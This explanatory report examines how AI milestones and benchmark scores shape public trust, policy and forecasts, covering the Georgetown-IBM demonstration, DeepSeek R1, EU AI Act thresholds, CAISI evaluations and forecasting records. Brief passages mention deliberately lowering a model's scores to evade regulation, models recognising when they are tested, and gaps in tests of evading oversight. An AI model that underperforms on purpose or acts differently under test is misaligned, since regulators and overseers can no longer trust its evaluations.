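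Presentation can also change what people believe about an AI's mind. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a video presenting language models as companions credited them with more developed thinking and emotions than other participants. Videos presenting the models as machines or tools had no such effect.

### A parenting chatbot's strange mistakes

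The third experiment used a real product, Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org that responds to each question with the closest match from a store of answers that people have checked. It sometimes picks the wrong answer, so the user gets good advice about something else.

Dreyfuss and Raux looked for pairs of useless answers to the same question in which one mistake was more understandable than the other. Asked which brand of car seat to buy, for example, Dewey once explained whether to put a car seat in the front or the back, and another time discussed brands of baby food. Parents rated the paired answers equally useless, but thought a reasonable person would be much more likely to misunderstand the question in one way than the other.

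The researchers then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the understandable mistakes and half the strange ones. The strange mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% and 3.3% respectively used Dewey, but these are only about six and 15 people, so the choice of link is better evidence.

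Parents who gave up on the chatbot Dewey over one bizarre answer were rejecting a tool that would usually have helped them. The mistake came from Dewey's matching software, and users rate most of its answers as very useful. If a pediatrician made a similar mistake, such as answering a question about car seats with advice on baby food, a parent would be right to worry about the pediatrician's other advice.

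Beliefs about what AI can do are only one influence on whether people use it. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed workers about tasks in their own jobs. Of those who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, only about 23% planned to use it within two weeks. Workers named their employers' restrictions and a need for training as the main obstacles.

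### Why a more capable model can serve its users worse

Dreyfuss and Raux's first two experiments covered only mathematics. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 examples of people generalizing from one AI answer to another. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and literature to logic puzzles. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate.

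When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimates. They generalized mainly between questions that seemed related, such as one on chemistry and one on metabolism. A milestone is therefore likely to change people's expectations mainly for tasks that seem related to it. For example, an AI passing the bar exam may raise expectations of its legal work without affecting what people think of its cooking advice.

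To find pairs that changed people's minds, the team trained a small language model on the early responses and used it to choose later questions. For random pairs, the model predicted a 46% chance that people would revise their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. People therefore seem more likely to learn from an AI's failures than from its successes.

People's generalizations from a model's answers were often wrong. Those who saw Llama 2 70B, an openly available model, solve a problem about household saving became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, but it got that question wrong. It also solved a soccer puzzle about players swapping positions and failed a nearly identical one.

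Such errors can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students usually learn first. Users of the first model discover that it can't do calculus and give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. Users of the second see it solve a multivariable problem and give it all three kinds of work. If they ask the same number of questions of each kind, a third of the answers will be wrong.

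Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by scoring how well people's expectations matched each model's answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored worst, at 0.466. For cautious users, who would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% confident in it, Alpaca scored best, at 0.392, and GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379.

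That reversal is weak evidence that GPT-4 would serve cautious users worse. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong and how much people doubted it on those questions. The scores imply that people were only a point or two more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers than in Alpaca's. Making fewer mistakes also barely improves GPT-4's score. And the researchers used a language model to predict what people would expect after seeing a single answer, rather than observing people using the eight models. The calculus example shows that a more capable model can give its users worse results, but how often this happens is unclear.

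### Whether new beliefs change political views

People who come to expect more of AI may still want the same policies. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 US adults. They told three groups that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many occupations by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three texts taken together made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Earlier dates had no more effect than later ones.

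UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 version significantly increased worry about job loss on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable. (The article reports that earlier dates made people slightly more anxious, which does not fit the abstract.) Another possible reason is that many participants were not surprised by the 2026 date. In a 2023 survey described in Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety*, the median US adult already expected AI to have "general intelligence" within two years.

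An average effect near zero can also result from changes in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave people in the United States and Germany research findings on how automation was likely to affect jobs. The findings made people less worried on average, but shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on what they already believed about the future of work.

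Political messages about AI seem to have some effect on public opinion. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either no statement or an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each statement mostly affected people who started with a different view, so it tended to bring opinions closer together.

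The statements did not make people more willing to act. Participants could say whether they would sign one of three petitions about AI. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced the share who said yes by about three percentage points, while the pessimistic statement made no clear difference. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining effect on the policies people wanted.

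Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for traditional redistribution. Unlike the experiments by Menon and Zhang and by Battiston and colleagues, this one showed people what an AI could do. It is the closest of these experiments to a milestone because each video showed a single success, though seeing an AI do part of one's own job is more personal than most news about AI.

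No published experiment appears to have randomly shown people real milestone headlines, or later corrections of them, and then measured their beliefs. The bar exam result would suit such an experiment. Researchers could show one group the "top 10%" headline, a second group the headline and Martínez's correction, and a third group neither, then ask all three what GPT-4 could do for a law firm. Without such a study, it is uncertain how much the exaggerated percentile changed anyone's beliefs, or whether the correction undid the change.

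Two registered trials cover related subjects. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people economics videos about how technology can replace workers or make them more productive. They have not posted results. *Anticipating AI* is about beliefs about technological progress and was due to end in September 2026. Its design has been kept private so that participants would not learn of it.

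### Knowledge, personal use, trust and party

Surveys often measure attitudes to AI without testing what people know about it. Battiston and colleagues did test this, asking whether language models use prediction techniques, follow fixed rules or replicate the human brain. Only 24% correctly chose prediction, fewer than the third expected from guessing. But someone could get this question wrong and still know from experience what a chatbot does well, so it is a poor measure of how well people understand AI's abilities.

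The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed about 1,300 US adults in February and March 2026 and interviewed most of them again in June and July. In the summer, 43% said they had heard, read or seen "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI. The survey had no questions about what respondents thought AI could do, so it cannot show whether those who had heard the most were also the best informed.

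In the first survey, 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 39% in the second, a difference well within the margin of error. But opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61% over the same months.

The summer figures also show how views differed with personal use and party.

| Group | Expect a negative impact on the country | Say the government has done too little to regulate AI |
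|---|---|---|
| Did not use AI in the past month | 54% | 71% |
| Used AI many times or almost daily | 29% | 63% |
| Democrats | 41% | 80% |
| Republicans | 36% | 58% |

Frequent users were much less pessimistic than people who had not used AI, but the two groups had fairly similar views on regulation. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations but differed greatly on regulation. Chatbot use therefore seems more closely linked to what people expect from AI, and party to what they want the government to do. Neither link proves a cause, because people who dislike AI may avoid it, and party members may be giving their usual view of regulation or of the current government. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) likewise found that Americans' concern about AI varied with their experience of chatbots, as well as with gender and trust in science.

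Party may matter less in Europe. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal requirements on AI depended largely on whether people thought the European Union's existing rules were adequate, and less on ideology. People who were interested in AI and looked for information about it knew more about the rules, but this knowledge did not lead directly to support for them.

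Trust in the companies that build AI also affects what people conclude. Only 23% of US adults in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey trusted AI companies to put safety before profits, and 63% supported a ban on artificial general intelligence smarter than people. Someone who distrusts a company might dismiss its announcement of a new record as advertising, or might believe it and want tighter rules as a result.

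## How milestones reach government decisions

A milestone can reach a government in three ways. Officials may cite it as a reason to act, as two US senators did with a Chinese AI model in 2025. A law may use test results to determine which companies have extra duties, as the EU's AI Act does. Or experts may include the result in an official report on what AI can do.

### The Georgetown–IBM translation demonstration

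On January 7, 1954, reporters in New York watched an IBM computer translate Russian sentences into English, including "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page the next day. Hutchins (2004) writes in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that machine translation has probably never had more influential publicity.

Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, had arranged the demonstration with IBM's Thomas J. Watson to show that machine translation was feasible and to attract research money. He chose Russian because US officials worried about how little they knew of events in the Soviet Union.

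The program had six rules and a vocabulary of 250 word stems and endings, each with at most two English translations. The stem *ugl-*, for example, could mean "coal" or "angle", and the program chose between them by checking the ending. Most of the sentences were short statements about chemistry, such as "They prepare TNT." There were no questions, negatives or compound sentences. With a larger dictionary, the program could have translated other chemistry sentences built on the same patterns. But the team had written entries and codes specifically for the sentences on general topics, which were the ones newspapers preferred to quote.

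The reporters mentioned the tiny vocabulary. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, quotes Dostert's warning that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. But IBM's press release also included Dostert's forecast that machines might translate important areas of several languages in "five, perhaps three, years". Few reporters repeated the release's comments on how difficult language was to program.

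Despite the publicity, Georgetown got no government money for this work until June 1956, when the National Science Foundation gave it a grant funded by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). By then Soviet researchers, who had seen reports of the demonstration, had built a similar prototype. Their interest seems to have prompted the American grant, though Dostert was also a good friend of the CIA's director. The demonstration may therefore have influenced the US government mainly through its effect on Soviet researchers. Within months of getting the money, the Georgetown team gave up on the 1954 method. Hutchins thinks that for years afterwards, sponsors funded machine translation too generously and with too few questions.

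### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the agencies paying for machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review it. *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the committee's 1966 report published by the National Academies, concludes that nobody had produced a useful machine translation of general scientific text without human editing. In one study, people reading unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct them, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

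The committee printed recent machine translations of an article on space biology, one of which began "Biological experiments, conducted on various/different cosmic aircraft". It then listed sentences from the 1954 demonstration, pointed out that they were more readable, and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers this comparison a major flaw in the report. The 1954 program only had to translate sentences it had been prepared for, while the later programs were translating unfamiliar text. The comparison made ten years of work look like a decline from a demonstration that had first made machine translation look almost ready.

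People remember the report for ending substantial US government funding of machine translation for about 20 years. Nelson (1967) wrote in Science that the report might give the field "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". But several projects had ended before the report came out, and Georgetown had received no funding since 1963. The committee also had reasons that did not depend on the comparison with 1954, such as its finding that the government already had more translators than it needed.

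The amount of money at stake is uncertain. *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, another chapter of the National Academies' report, gives the often-repeated figure of $20 million over ten years for machine translation and "closely related subjects". Hutchins estimates that American research on machine translation alone received about $12–13 million.

### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek claimed to match OpenAI, reportedly for a small fraction of what American companies spent (The Washington Times, 2025). Investors panicked and sold shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and in other US technology companies.

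The best-known cost figure, about $5.6 million, was for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. It comes from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies the hours of chip time by an assumed rental price:

2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek stated in the same report that it had left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes the further training that turned V3 into R1. It is reasonable to compare it with what another company spent on a final training run, but misleading to compare it with a company's whole research budget.

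On January 29, Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia chips and found ways around US export controls, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025). Five days later, Democratic senator Warren and Republican senator Hawley (2025) wrote to him that R1 rivaled leading US models and that "DeepSeek is an export control failure." They asked for limits on sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip for running trained models, and for a stronger version of a new chip export rule.

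Lutnick said DeepSeek got its chips through theft and evasion. The senators mostly blamed a loophole in the 2022 export controls, which had let Nvidia keep selling a slightly weaker chip, the H800, to Chinese customers for over a year.

People could also have cited R1 as an argument against export controls. If a company can match American models with few chips, limiting its supply of chips may achieve little. The senators believed that DeepSeek had needed a large stock of advanced chips and would have done worse without them. Who was right depended on how many chips DeepSeek had used in all its research. R1's test scores don't measure that, and the $5.6 million figure leaves out most of the research.

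The senators cited R1 in their letter, but they might have asked for the same things without it. Many of their complaints were older, such as those about chip smuggling and a Chinese chipmaker they accused of violating the controls since 2023. R1 may have given them a good occasion to repeat demands they already supported. Researchers could test this by comparing what the same officials asked for before and after a milestone, or by briefing some officials on it, chosen at random, and not others. The experiments on political messages described above tested members of the public rather than officials. The archives on the Georgetown demonstration go back 70 years but don't show how much the demonstration, Soviet competition and Dostert's friendships each contributed to the grant.

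### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

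This comparison did not test the senators' claim that R1 rivaled leading American models when it came out, because it used later American models such as GPT-5, which was released about seven months after R1. The evaluation also found that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but the alarm in January had been about the cost of training models.

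In a later evaluation of another Chinese model, CAISI published scores for the original R1 beside those of GPT-5.

| Benchmark | R1 | GPT-5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 87.5% | 89.8% | 2.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 72.6% | 86.9% | 14.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 58.3% | 91.9% | 33.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 25.4% | 63.0% | 37.6 |
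| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 16.7% | 73.5% | 56.8 |

An official who saw only the first row would think R1 was nearly as good as a much newer American model, while one who saw only the last row would think R1 was hardly a competitor.

### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a category for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", whose developers must do more testing and reporting. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which regulators assess with technical tools that include benchmarks. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also add models it considers equivalent, and it can change the threshold and add benchmarks as the technology develops.

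DeepSeek's V3 shows why a computing threshold may not be enough. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and V3 uses 37 billion of them for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or about a third of the threshold. R1 would have exceeded the threshold only if its additional training had taken twice as much computation as V3's. The model that alarmed US senators was therefore probably below the European threshold, and regulators would have needed benchmarks or a Commission decision to put it in the category.

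Article 51 does not specify which benchmarks to use or what score is high enough. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research center, proposes combining several benchmarks into one measure. Its examples include MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, a set of hard mathematics problems and the coding test HumanEval. The weights come from principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. Regulators would then choose a reference model to set the threshold.

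Suppose the four benchmarks have weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and a new model from Alder, the invented company, scores 80, 70, 90 and 90. Its combined score is

0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 90 = 81

If the threshold is 80, Alder has extra duties. It could avoid them by making its model answer two more questions in every hundred wrong, which would lower the combined score to 79. Because a company may want to show its regulator low scores even if it wants high ones for a press release, Hobbhahn and colleagues include measures against deliberate underperformance.

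They also recommend that experts oversee the choice of benchmarks and that regulators update the method every six months. Contamination may already have inflated scores on HumanEval, for example.

Better capability scores would still not measure danger directly. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) points out that a model could score below the leading models on general tests and still help someone carry out a cyberattack. It proposes adding safety benchmarks as a second way for models to enter the category. To limit costs, only models above a capability threshold, or intended for high-risk uses, would go through the most rigorous safety tests. But a dangerous model could then miss those tests if it fell below the threshold and was intended for general use.

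In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well common benchmarks cover the risks that concern European regulators. They used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU AI Act's Code of Practice, which gives developers more detailed guidance than the Act itself. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions were about a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% were about unreliable performance. No questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or do AI research on its own.

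Almost 90% of the questions came from two benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of social bias, and the researchers left out tests of coding and mathematics. Unsurprisingly, these questions don't test whether a model can copy itself. The study is good evidence that regulators cannot rely on these six benchmarks, but more specialized tests exist, including METR's tests of AI agents and CAISI's tests of hacking.

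Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that regulators should not rely on benchmarks at all. They contrast safety benchmarks with crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at 50 km/h, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has a similar theory of AI models, so good behavior in a test does not guarantee good behavior elsewhere. To show this, they gave 11 models 160 harmful requests, each in 20 versions with slightly different surrounding instructions. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for one it varied by 20%. Instead of relying on benchmarks, they would require human oversight wherever AI is used for high-risk purposes, such as medical diagnosis, and clear warnings for other uses.

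The models in this experiment were fairly small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, so leading models may be more consistent. The objection is also weaker against Article 51 than against a law that certifies models as safe. Article 51 uses benchmarks to decide which models need closer examination, and a somewhat unreliable test can be good enough for that if regulators can correct its mistakes.

### Official reports on AI capabilities

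Few officials have time to read benchmark papers, so many rely on summaries. The most international of these, the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, reports milestones such as the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad results but warns against inferring too much from tests. It describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests done before a model's release do not reliably predict how useful or risky the model will be in practice, and notes that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. The report also describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt ineffective rules if they act early but leave people unprotected if they wait for better evidence.

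Such reports also go out of date quickly. This one appeared in February 2026, seven months before OpenAI published its AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem. An official who relied on it that autumn would have underestimated what AI could do in mathematics.

CAISI also publishes shorter reports on individual models, which show how much the choice of tests matters. In May 2026 it reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. V4 was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI (2026) had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make V4 look bad.

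CAISI combined the results using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Each additional 200 points of ability triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus should solve about 75% of the tasks that V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

That difference came from only some of the tests. V4 scored 90% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 91% for Opus, and was slightly ahead on all three mathematics contests. But it trailed Opus, 44% to 60%, on a software test that CAISI keeps private, and 32% to 46% on a cybersecurity test. CAISI gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. With more weight on science and mathematics, V4 would have looked closer to the leading models.

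### How far behind open-weight models are

Governments care how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones because the lag suggests how long a dangerous ability will stay under the control of a few companies. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can recall it, and users who run it themselves can get around its safeguards.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the model had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the text ranking on Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better answer. A week later, British and American government testers published a preliminary study of K3's hacking skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the most capable American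 models completed 28.5. The study also tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained the ability to run any code, the most serious kind of access, in an average of 20 cases, while K3 did not gain it in any.

Both results can be right, because Arena's voters were not asking K3 to break into networks. The government study used only a few tests, and it did not find K3 harmless. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

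By late 2026 the best open-weight models were about three months behind on general benchmarks and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The first estimate is from Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), which compares them with the best publicly available closed models. The second is from Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). The estimates were published about seven weeks apart, so newer open-weight models may explain part of the difference.

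Open-weight models sometimes lag less in cybersecurity than in overall ability. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the overall ability of an American model from six months earlier and the hacking ability of a model from four months earlier.

The right figure depends on the decision. A government that wants hospitals to fix their software before attackers can download a model that hacks as well as today's best should plan around the cybersecurity estimate of six to seven months. An agency deciding whether to run an open-weight model for office work will care more about the general estimate of three months. If the agency may use only American models, Raschka calculates a lag of about six months, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

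## Whether people have expected too much or too little progress

Most forecasts of AI's test scores, its performance in mathematics and AI companies' revenue have turned out too low, which is the opposite of what would be expected if milestones mainly led people to overestimate AI. However, well-known predictions that AI would soon replace workers or outdo people at everything have mostly overestimated its progress.

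### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

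Todd's own forecasts were too low as well. Some came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. LEAP's organizers started the panel because few people had systematically recorded what these groups expect, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

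Todd attributes part of this error to misjudging how scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 10% to 20% is no harder than going from 2% to 4%. Suppose a model starts at 2%, and its odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) triple every six months. Its next five scores will be about 6%, 16%, 36%, 62% and 83%. A forecaster who sees the first rise of four points and adds four more every six months will expect only 22% for the fifth score.

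Todd chose which forecasts to score and had argued since March 2025 that progress would be fast, so other people's scores are a useful check on his. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Quantity | When they answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
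|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

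These enthusiasts predicted benchmark results well, but they expected about half the revenue the companies reached and three times the actual level of public concern. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date figure in the survey. Revenue actually started at about $6.4 billion and grew 4.8-fold in a year, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

Their FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was higher than Todd's for 2026. Many of them answered just after OpenAI announced its inflated o3 score, and Todd answered after Epoch AI had published a much lower one. The inflated score may have led to the better forecast, since other models soon passed it.

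### An older tournament and newer surveys

The longest record comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 superforecasters and experts in various risks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions that had known answers by 2025. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the results AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given them 24.6%. The Olympiad gold medal of July 2025 surprised both groups most. Superforecasters had put its chance at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%.

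Those four results are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to miss all of them. But the forecasters did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

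Later forecasts, made after several years of rapid progress, were still low. At the end of 2025, LEAP's median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. One reader commented that the test had only 15 hard problems, so 33% meant five, and that earlier models had solved three between them. A score on 15 problems has a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the jump looks more dramatic than it was. Todd, however, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

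In April and May 2026, the panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks for the end of the year. The median forecasts were between 3 and 4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Superforecasters may no longer be the group that expects the slowest progress. In that survey, their median date for AI reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Panelists also rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, as they had nine months earlier. On average, superforecasters raised their ratings by 0.39 levels, experts by 0.20, and the public, who had started lowest, by 0.07.

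### The boldest predictions

Optimists do much worse in other scorings. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* adds another failure, a software developer's bet on artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2025. It also credits Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, with correctly predicting that no single system would manage more than four tasks on an agreed list that year.

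A collection of the most publicized predictions will overrepresent those that were too bold, much as press releases overrepresent good scores. Strict deadlines also turn late successes into failures. In March 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. The Ledger counts this as a miss. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's own code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). The prediction therefore came true a year late at one company that builds such models, which is weak evidence about code written elsewhere.

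*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes very fast progress towards AI that can automate AI research. Its writers graded their own predictions in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted speed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. But the second grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had been much too high, so part of the increase may come from this omission. Their biggest error was to greatly overestimate how much Americans would worry about AI, as the people in the 2025 survey also did.

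### What test scores say about the economy

AI companies' revenue has grown faster than even optimists expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion. But Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

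These sums are still small compared with a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. A company's revenue can grow tenfold without visibly affecting GDP, so the forecasters who underestimated revenue could still be right that AI would not yet have changed growth or employment much.

Economists' forecasts for 2030 connect AI progress only loosely to economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, superforecasters and the public. On average, the economists gave a 47% chance to a "moderate" scenario, in which AI can do five-day coding tasks and run laboratories with some supervision, and 14% to a "rapid" one, in which it outperforms all humans at many tasks. But their median growth forecast was 2.5% a year, compared with about 2.0% in typical official and private forecasts. They expected delays while firms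 adopted AI, shortages of power and chips, and an aging population.

Even in the rapid scenario, they expected growth of only about 3.5%. If 2.5% is an average over all the scenarios, growth outside the rapid one must be

(2.5 − 0.14 × 3.5) / 0.86 ≈ 2.34%

Now suppose a run of astonishing benchmark results convinces an economist that the rapid scenario is twice as likely, at 28%. The forecast becomes

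0.28 × 3.5 + 0.72 × 2.34 ≈ 2.66%

which is less than 0.2 percentage points higher. Someone who accepts these economists' view of adoption could therefore be badly wrong about benchmarks and hardly wrong about GDP. Whether that view is right will not be clear for years.

Forecasting scores accurately also does not show who is right about larger questions. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks.

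Small changes in wording can also greatly affect long-range forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor. Some of that 69-year gap could be the time firms would take to adopt the machines, but Sarma and colleagues note that different ways of asking about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

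### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind more than a thousand problems, some of them easy to state but very hard to solve.

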